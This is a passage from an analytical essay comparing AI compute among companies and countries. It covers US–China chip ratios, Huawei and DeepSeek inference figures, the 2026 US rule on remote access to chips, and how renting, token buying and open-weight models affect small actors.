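Several of these suppliers also compete with Anthropic. Amazon and Google own part of the company, rent it chips and resell Claude, while developing their own models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. Anthropic has had to turn to smaller cloud companies, at higher cost. A developer with a sought-after model can obtain chips as long as their owners prefer collecting rent to using the chips to compete. SpaceX's 90-day clause allows SpaceX to reconsider that choice every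 few months.

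## The United States and China

The deals between SpaceX, Anthropic and Google changed which American company used the chips, but not how much compute the US had. Chips move less freely between countries, because the US government restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China. Lennart Heim's 2025 commentary for RAND applies the claim about compute to this rivalry most fully. He predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the US would still be ahead because it could run far more copies.

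### One good model, few copies

Heim explains that China can build competitive models with much less compute because training one model takes only a small part of a country's chips. Even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train one. He compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make many of them or try many new designs.

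If the US had 10 million chips, China had 1 million, and the best model took 100,000 chips to train, a Chinese company could train an equally good model if it could get a tenth of China's chips. But the US could then run ten times as many copies. Heim calls the copies "virtual employees" and expects the US to have proportionally more of them in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. Their work would raise productivity and, over time, national power. A country with less compute can also support fewer frontier developers and has less AI labor to sell abroad.

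This reasoning fails when a single training run needs more chips than the smaller country can gather. If training the best model took two million chips, China could not train it. Heim says export controls may therefore hurt more as training runs grow, especially since China would need about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to replace 100,000 Nvidia B200s.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. It argues that China only has to concentrate enough chips in one lab to match the best American lab, so national totals are not what matters. The two disagree mostly because CSIS is concerned with who first builds a very advanced system, while Heim is concerned with how much work AI does across the economy. Chinese companies were also far from pooling their chips in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much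 on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Heim's prediction that American and Chinese models would be equally good was nearly right. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. That gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. But preferences between short answers are weak evidence of how well models do long tasks. By November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' broader index and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. China can now run fewer copies of its models, and those models are weaker,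 so a ratio of chips understates the American advantage on tasks that only the best models can do.

The ratio also overstates how many AI employees work in the American economy, because some American chips serve foreign users. US models drew about 93 percent of the world's visits to major chatbot sites in August 2025, according to RAND (2026), and many of those visits came from outside the US. An American chip that does work for a German company adds to Germany's AI labor. The US could redirect that chip in a crisis, so it still counts toward American power.

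### Six times the compute, or ten

Heim writes in his article that the US has roughly ten times as much compute as China, but his chart gives the US 77 percent of the total and China 12 percent, a ratio of about six. By his reasoning, the US would have either about six or about ten AI employees for every one in China.

CSIS put the US lead over China at only threefold because it counted chips regardless of their speed. It projected 14.3 million AI chips for the US at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million for China, though one of its headings says 4.8 million. The Chinese total includes 1.9 million chips that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls, mostly H20s, which have about 15 percent of an H100's peak compute. At the conversion rates used by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the 4.6 million chips come to roughly 1.9 million H100e. According to Epoch AI, five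 American companies alone owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100e, which is more than seven times the Chinese figure.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up all the ways Chinese companies get compute, as of spring 2026:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
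| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs for its workloads and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers until they finished, but the second warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

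Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. If all the compute that Chinese companies don't use is counted as American, the US has six times as much as China. The ratio rises to ten if the chips that Chinese companies rent are also counted as American, on the grounds that US rules can cut off access to them. Both ratios are somewhat too high because other countries have chips too. The same difference in definition might explain the two numbers in Heim's article, though he doesn't mention it.

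Estimates of smuggled and rented chips are very uncertain. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after reports of a single plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount of rented compute to between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. At the top of that range, Chinese companies would be using more than half of the world's AI compute. That is hard to believe, but cloud companies don't publish enough data to rule it out.

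More recent estimates are higher because everyone's stock is growing. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that China had 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and will have 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China is getting around US sanctions through the cloud"). (CSIS's 4.6 million was a number of chips, not H100e.) China's stock would not quite double on this forecast, while the world's has been growing 2.6-fold to 3.3-fold a year, so China's share would fall. The forecast assumed that China could keep renting more chips abroad, which a US rule has restricted since November 2026.

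Chip controls are one reason for the gap, and lower Chinese investment is another. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that the largest American data center builders would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's. That ratio of 7.5 is close to the ratio of the two countries' compute. Chinese companies might invest more if they could buy better chips, so it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain without the controls.

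### What Huawei can make

China gets most of its compute from foreign chips, so its own production shows how much it could add without them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so its output equals 23 million H100 equivalents, 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Feith cites a larger gap, an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much compute as all American chip designers combined.

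A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's chip production, and the company's stockpile of foreign HBM will probably run out in 2026. Half of its chips that year are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory. Epoch AI expects only 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips to contain Chinese-made HBM.

Nvidia's lead is smaller in memory bandwidth, which often limits how many agents a chip can run:

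| Huawei chips included | Nvidia's lead in peak compute | Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| All chips made in 2026 | 26 times | about 18 times |
| Chips with Chinese-made HBM, 2026 | almost 200 times | 71 times |
| Chips with Chinese-made HBM, 2028 | about 100 times | 32 times |

Epoch AI published the other figures, but the figure of 18 is a rough calculation from its chip mix. The 240,000 chips with Chinese-made HBM can each read 4 terabytes per second, and together they have 1/71 of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's production. Huawei's other chips raise its total to about four times that, or roughly 1/18 of Nvidia's.

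Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM should shrink from 73 times to 11 times between 2026 and 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia will put much more computing power into each chip, and its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, so more memory alone would not let Huawei catch up. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would still make only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, far below the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

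Foreign chips could change the balance faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double ChinaTalk's total for China. Since January 2026, the US has considered applications to sell H200s to China, but the Chinese government has in effect blocked imports to help its own chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Beijing is giving up some AI labor, at least in the short run, to become less dependent on foreign chips.

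The difference in chips is visible at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images of the cooling equipment, that the site had 81,000 H100e running on 170 megawatts in August 2026. That is about 7 percent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* ("China has the energy, but not the chips"), a Spanish report on Epoch AI's findings. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, roughly half the 920 that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI. Xataka reports that if each used its country's newest chips, a Chinese site would have about 40 percent of the compute of an American site with the same power.

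Epoch AI expects a new building to bring Horinger to 141,000 H100e in early 2028. The building would add about 36 percent to the site's peak compute but perhaps 70 percent to its memory bandwidth, because its Ascend 950DT chips have high memory bandwidth relative to their compute. The increase in memory bandwidth is probably the better guide to how much the building would add to the site's capacity to run agents.

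### DeepSeek's results on Ascend chips

On December 1, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published data from customers' use of its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950DT chips. The average request had about 98,000 tokens of input, so much of the traffic probably came from agents or other long tasks.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 17 percent of the peak 8-bit compute of Nvidia's GB200 but half its memory bandwidth, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the 950DT generated about 37 percent as much revenue per hour as a competing chip, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* ("DeepSeek publishes inference data for Huawei chips"). Both chips ran the same model at the same prices, so revenue is a fair measure of how much text they processed. By that measure, peak compute understates the relative output of a 950DT by a factor of about two.

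The comparison varies with the kind of work. For reading input, a 950DT was about a third as fast as Nvidia's chip. For writing output, it produced 42 percent as much as Nvidia's chip in the live data, but only about 30 percent as much at equal speed per user. DeepSeek raised the output of each chip from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second by improving the software and spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32. None of that gain would appear in a count of H100e.

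These results still leave Huawei far behind in total capacity. If each of the 1.5 million Ascend chips made in 2026 were equivalent to 37 percent of a Blackwell, together they would equal 555,000 Blackwells. Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips, almost 11 times as many. This comparison understates Nvidia's lead, because most of Huawei's chips have less bandwidth than the 950DT and some of Nvidia's are faster than Blackwells.

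The Ascend chips compare better with Blackwell chips once price is taken into account. DeepSeek earned about $17.60 an hour from each 950DT and $47.50 from each Blackwell. Epoch AI assumes that the chips cost around $20,000 and $40,000 respectively, so the 950DT earns about three quarters as much per dollar of purchase price. Deutsche Bank estimates that DeepSeek keeps about 80 percent of its revenue from the model after paying to serve it on Ascend chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%* ("Deutsche Bank estimates an 80 percent gross margin for DeepSeek on Huawei Ascend"). Other companies may pay Huawei more, and DeepSeek did not disclose its costs. Even so, Chinese companies seem to be able to run agents profitably on Chinese chips, and their main problem seems to be how few of the chips exist.

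The Deutsche Bank analyst also notes that large training runs still depend on advanced foreign compute. Huawei's newest chips are much better suited to running models than to training them. This reverses part of Heim's argument, since he expected China to manage to train a few strong models but lack the chips to run them widely.

### Anthropic's case for intelligence

Anthropic's paper on 2028 describes two possible futures. In the first, the US has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying its models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the US has done neither, and Chinese models are close to the frontier or have passed it.

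The paper ranks intelligence first partly because the country with the best model can use a new ability before anyone else has it. Anthropic's example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything similar. Anthropic also expects the most capable models to win more customers, so intelligence would help on the other fronts too. Compute matters mainly as a way to get intelligence, since more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

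Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view. It sells expensive closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and the policies it recommends would weaken its Chinese competitors. Its argument may still be right, and the size of the lead it describes can be checked against an outside estimate.

Heffernan reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, which found that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should put American models about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, because Chinese developers recover roughly half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. (China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation.) If each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same amount of time, it adds about 3.25 months:

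lead without distillation = 3.25 months × log₂(ratio of training compute)

By this rule, stopping distillation would produce a 13-month lead without any new restrictions on chips. A 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's training compute. If distillation continued to recover half the lead, even a 12-month lead would require that same advantage. The lower end of Anthropic's range therefore depends much more on protecting models from distillation than on widening the gap in chips. The rule is crude, since nobody has observed a gap near 170-fold.

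A lead of six months or a year matters most where the first user gains something lasting, as in a cyberattack or in research that speeds up the next model. It matters less for routine office work, because a Chinese company can automate the same jobs half a year later. After that, the number of copies of a model it can run depends on its chips. Anthropic concedes that China could overcome a deficit in intelligence if it put nearly equal models to work faster and persuaded other countries to adopt them.

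### Efficiency, adoption and robots

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers and companies mostly pursue different goals in AI from their American counterparts. They focus on efficient models, widespread use, and putting AI into machines. He attributes this partly to government priorities and partly to a shortage of compute and capital.

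The efficiency argument is a problem for Heim's ratio, which holds only if an AI employee needs the same compute in both countries. Suppose the US used all its chips for top models and China used all of its for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At Li and Bye's figure of between 11 and 57 cheap agents for each top-tier one, China could run 1.1 to 5.7 times as many agents as the US with a tenth of the compute.

That would not give China an exclusive advantage, because DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model. American companies can run it on their own chips whenever an agent that needs little compute is good enough, and then they have more of those agents too. China would keep the advantage only if American developers had nothing as efficient and Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, which Anthropic says some have begun to do.

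The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how China could gain an advantage by using AI in industry. Factories install AI, their operations produce data that competitors can't get, and developers use the data to improve industrial AI, which more factories then install. Open models need less compute to deploy, so this process would depend less and less on advanced chips. China also leads in installing industrial robots, which gives it many places to start the process.

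But a robot installation does not show that a factory uses modern AI, and so far the argument rests more on how the process could work than on measured gains. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that observers often mistake Chinese government plans for achievements. She also points out that developers can't easily turn raw data into the specialized data that now drives much of the progress at the frontier. This objection is stronger against claims about the best general models than against the Commission's argument, because a model that detects faulty welds may need only many pictures of welds.

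Widespread use of AI also takes compute. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing wants AI to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries by 2030, but that the chip shortage forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions. Companies may be able to avoid this choice if they deploy small industrial models, but not if they supply agents for most of an economy's office workers.

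DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a campus in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* ("DeepSeek has opened the source code of DeepInfer"). If each chip runs 37 percent as many V4 Pro agents as a GB300 did in Nvidia's test, the campus could run about 3.4 million agents, which would work as many hours as 14 million full-time employees. But this one campus would need half as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

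### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, and in 2025 it added more than eight times as much generating capacity. Heffernan argues in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that energy will therefore decide the contest. Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a related argument on a podcast, asking why China couldn't connect four or ten times as many chips when its energy is practically free. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China has fewer and worse chips.

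The production figures support ChinaTalk's argument. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's new building will use about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need only 2.7 gigawatts, and the 160,000 chips DeepSeek has announced would use less than a third of the one gigawatt planned for its campus. Heffernan himself estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of China's data center capacity.

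Electricity could decide the contest between the US and China only after China had solved most of its chip problem, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before 2030. Cheap power helps China use the chips it has, since it needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as the US for the same compute. That advantage could become more valuable if the US runs short of power. But even if half the chips Nvidia makes in 2028 had no power, the other half would have about 50 times the peak compute of all the chips Huawei could make that year with Chinese memory.

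### AI use per worker

The best way to compare these views would be to measure how much useful work AI does per worker in the two economies. China has about four times as many people, so if the US has six to ten times the compute, it has roughly 24 to 40 times as much per person. If Heim is right, American workers should get far more help from AI, even on tasks that both countries' models do equally well. If the adoption-first view is right, the difference should be much smaller than the gap in chips, especially in manufacturing. If Anthropic is right, the American advantage should be largest on tasks that only the newest models can do, and should shrink on each task once Chinese models catch up.

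Existing measures are a poor basis for comparing how much work AI does in the United States and China. Visits to chatbot sites leave out open-weight models that companies run on their own servers, as a Chinese factory might. Token counts can mislead even more. TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek handles 155 trillion tokens a day, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in autumn 2025, but most of DeepSeek's tokens are probably cached text. A useful survey would cover the same occupations in both countries and measure how many hours people would have needed to do the work that AI completed.

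Low use of AI in China could be due to a shortage of chips or to companies being slow to reorganize their work. If Chinese developers had to limit their customers or raise prices while demand grew, that would suggest a shortage of compute, while idle chips and few customers would suggest slow adoption. In late 2026, the problem looks more like a shortage of compute. Alibaba's chief executive warned that the company's lack of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and Tencent's president said that training of its models would slow, according to Hindustan Times. But Tencent's warning is about training new models, so it does not show that the company lacks chips to run the models it already has.

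## Actors that rent compute or own little of it

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent more than a third of their compute abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Renting doesn't reduce the number of AI agents an actor can run at a given time, but the chips' owner or a government may be able to cut off the actor's access.

### Owning chips, renting chips and buying tokens

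An actor can also do without chips and pay a developer or hosting company for the tokens its agents read and write. The table compares the control an actor has in each case:

| | Owned chips | Rented chips | Purchased tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the work? | The owner and the government where the chips are | Also the data center operator, within the contract | Also the token seller |
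| Who can see the work? | The owner | Mainly the renter | The seller |
| Who sets the price? | Mostly fixed at purchase | The operator and renter, until the contract ends | The seller |
| Who can change the model? | The owner | The renter | The seller |

Token sellers have the most power over their customers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that a developer selling access to its model can charge for use and add safeguards against misuse. It can also watch for patterns in customers' activity. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A person familiar with Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, said that such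 safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation. A buyer who loses one seller can switch to another only if the other has a good enough model.

A renter chooses its own model and can keep its work fairly private, but depends on the operator. SpaceX, for example, can end its deal with Anthropic on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

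Even owners may have to accept conditions. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), Chinese buyers of certain licensed American chips must screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Still, governments find it easier to block the next shipment than to switch off chips already running. In May, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that chips for companies headquartered in China need a license, but it let legitimate data center operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice."

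Renting was expensive in 2026. At the $3.30 per H100e-hour that Anthropic first paid SpaceX, a B200 would cost about $66,000 a year to rent, while a Blackwell chip costs around $40,000 to buy. An owner also has to pay for the building, the network and the power, but much of the rent was probably a premium for getting chips immediately.

Token buyers also pay for the model. At the same rental price, a GB300 costs about $11 an hour and can run 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, or 20 cents per agent-hour. A Fable 5 agent needs 32 to 63 times as much hardware, so it costs $6 to $12 an hour to run. Li and Bye's revenue estimate implies that customers pay around $50 an hour. The difference has to cover training, idle capacity and profit. Customers can't avoid paying it by renting chips and running the model themselves, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model.

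### The US rule on rented chips

Since October 2023, US rules have required a license to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules didn't specify whether renting computing time on the chips to such an entity counted as sending them for it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also advised that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

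Companies built data centers in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts this practice. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a foreign data center that supplies more than a set amount of compute to Chinese companies. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The same rules apply to companies from Macau and 21 other places under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

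Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure based on a chip's peak calculation speed. This is equivalent to 757 H100s. The rule adds up the compute at linked data centers, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing the chips among sites that share work.

The rule also covers these cases:

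- **Chips already installed.** If an operator starts using its chips to supply Chinese customers above the limit, it needs a license even if it did not import them. Operators that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027 to get one, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).
- **Intermediaries.** Compute counts toward the limit if a non-Chinese customer uses it to train models for a Chinese company or to supply models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). On that wording, a Chinese company could not necessarily avoid the rule by buying tokens from a foreign host.
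- **Unknown customers.** If a data center cannot or will not say who its customers are, the law presumes that the chip seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

Operators may therefore need to know who owns their customers, who their customers' customers are and how the capacity is used, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Renters will have less privacy as a result.

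Data centers that only run recommendation systems for shops or social media are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. The text also doesn't cover data centers inside the US, because chips there have not been exported, but it does cover American companies' data centers abroad.

The number of agents an operator can run under the limit depends heavily on the chip. Three racks of GB300s, with 216 GPUs in total, stay just below the limit and could run about 12,400 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at the rate Nvidia reported. The limit also allows 757 H200s, but these could run only about 1,060 agents. TPP doesn't measure memory, so an operator with the newest chips can supply nearly 12 times as many agents without a license.

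The limit restricts training much more than running agents. ChinaTalk's median estimate for the compute Chinese companies rent abroad is about a million H100e. Keeping all of it below the limit would take more than 1,300 unconnected data centers. A company could still run agents that way, but it couldn't easily train a large model. The chips would have to share results constantly, and connecting the data centers would make them count as one. BIS says it wants to prevent Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models, so this difference fits the rule's purpose.

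BIS may not have the power to impose all of this. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covered rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's compute, and it asks violators to report themselves. Before BIS announced the new rule, Nvidia told operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

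### What Moonshot could lose

Moonshot rents compute to train its models and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The source said Moonshot couldn't find enough compute in China to make up the loss.

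The forecast comes from one unnamed person and assumes a complete cutoff. BIS will consider license requests case by case, so some operators may be able to keep serving Moonshot. But The Business Times, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data center. At SpaceX's original price for Anthropic, $150 million would rent about 5,200 H100e for a year, nearly seven times the new limit.

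Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe, where the rule applies to American chips as it does in Indonesia. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

Delays at Chinese developers can have causes other than the chip rule. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed that date. One source partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan told VOA that blocking distillation slows updates to existing models, while limits on rented compute mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models.

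Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but he thinks the move to Chinese chips could eventually make the industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. A Chinese developer that rents the best chips can train better models now, but it would lose more if the US cut off access.

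### Countries with few AI data centers

Most countries have no large AI data center. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford checked what nine large cloud companies offered at the end of 2024 and found AI computing hubs in only 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The survey left out private clusters and did not measure the size of each hub, so it is a better guide to where customers could rent compute than to how much each country had. Epoch AI, which does measure size, estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

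A country without data centers can still use AI agents over the internet, but it has little say if a foreign seller raises prices or a foreign government blocks access. Having data centers on its territory doesn't necessarily solve that problem. Malaysia imported many advanced chips, but when a Malaysian data center rents its chips to a Chinese developer, they add to the developer's AI workforce rather than Malaysia's.

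The November rule also gives American companies an advantage in some of these countries. Advanced chips now need a license to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a license for chips that Microsoft could install in Malaysia without one. Suppliers using this exception must send BIS monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Business Times, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

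The United Arab Emirates has tried to get more compute by working with American companies. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology group, would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Reuters described a draft agreement between the US and UAE governments that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies.

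In November 2025, the US allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. Those chips could run about two million DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, which would work as many hours as more than eight million full-time employees. The UAE, G42's home country, has roughly 11 million people. A gigawatt of GB300s could run about 23 million agents, but Stargate UAE's operators would decide what most of the agents there did. The UAE would have some bargaining power because it could cut off the site's electricity, but it could not run OpenAI's models on the chips without OpenAI's cooperation.

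Holland & Knight says the November rule also requires a license for chips going to the UAE, except for transactions among preapproved entities. BIS's summary lists only the other five countries. Either way, G42's case shows that an actor can own chips and still need a foreign government's permission to buy more.

### Whether cheaper agents help small actors

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls quickly. Pilz and colleagues note that training a system to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe two consequences, using an idea that Tucker and colleagues developed for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every actor gets better performance for the same money,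 including those that were already ahead.

Their model can be written as:

performance = f(g(money))

Here g converts money into computing operations, and f converts operations into performance. Better chips improve g and better algorithms improve f. If everyone gets the same improvements, large investors reach each new ability before smaller ones.

Pilz and colleagues were writing about training, but much the same reasoning applies to running agents. Suppose that a small country's tax agency spends $3.4 million a year on rented GB300s, enough for 2,000 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at 20 cents an hour. It needs 10,000 to check every tax return on time. A large company spends $17 billion and has 10 million agents. Then the cost per agent falls tenfold:

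| | Before | After a tenfold fall in cost | If the company also triples its spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax agency | 2,000 agents | 20,000 agents | 20,000 agents |
| Large company | 10 million agents | 100 million agents | 300 million agents |
| Company's agents per agency agent | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

The agency used to have a fifth of the agents it needed for this job, and now it has twice as many as it needs. The company still has 5,000 or even 15,000 times as many as the agency, but that doesn't matter for this job. If the price of AI performance kept falling 47 percent per quarter, the rate Stewart reports, the tenfold fall would take about 11 months.

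Tax returns are a favorable example because the amount of work is fixed. Pilz and colleagues call a similar limit a performance ceiling, beyond which improvements add little practical value. For example, software could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so the leaders had little left to gain and smaller actors could catch up.

The agency would gain much less if it were competing with other AI users. Suppose it has 2,000 agents but needs 10,000 because tax evaders use agents to hide income. If both sides then get ten times as many agents, the agency will have 20,000 but may need 100,000 to keep up, which would leave it with the same fifth of what it needs. Pilz and colleagues give trading and lawsuits as examples of competition in which even a small lead can be very valuable. They add that when better models no longer help much, large actors may still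 have an advantage in defense because they can run more copies or faster ones.

Efficiency gains also don't reach everyone equally. Large developers can hire the best researchers, keep their algorithms secret and design their own chips. An owner of old chips benefits from better software but has to buy new chips to benefit from better hardware. Hardware can account for a large part of the gain, since in Nvidia's results the GB300 supports 24 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. A renter can move to newer chips when its contract ends, which makes renting more attractive to a small actor that can't afford to replace its hardware every two years.

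### Downloading a model

Open-weight models let an actor avoid the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer that releases a model's parameters can no longer charge users or enforce its rules. The tax agency in the example could not afford to train DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it can download the model and needs only 35 GB300s to run 2,000 agents.

Even an actor with no chips gains some independence by using an open-weight model that several hosts sell. If one host raises its price, the actor can buy tokens from the same model elsewhere. A customer of a closed model would have to switch to a different model, which may handle the work less well.

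Publishing a model also helps a developer that has too few chips. A few days after Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it acknowledged users' complaints that the model was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* points out that foreign hosts could run Chinese models on Nvidia chips that Chinese developers could not buy. Moonshot's shortage of compute therefore limited its own service more than it limited the total number of Kimi agents worldwide.

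Small actors that use this route depend on someone else to keep training and publishing new models. If the US rule doubles the time between Moonshot's releases, a tax agency in Africa that uses Kimi will wait longer for a better model, even though the rule does not restrict the agency.

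## What a purchased workforce means for wages, profits and government power

An employer who can rent an AI agent has little reason to pay a person more than the agent costs for the same work. Economists began studying the consequences decades before such agents existed. In several of their models, once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. The models differ on whether workers would end up poorer or just get a smaller share of a larger economy.

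### Hanson's machine minds

The economist Robin Hanson announced one of these models to a mailing list in September 1998, in a post titled *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The paper itself, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, covers AI systems and also "uploads," which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Anyone who can pay for the hardware can add another mind of either kind, so total labor is:

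L = H + U
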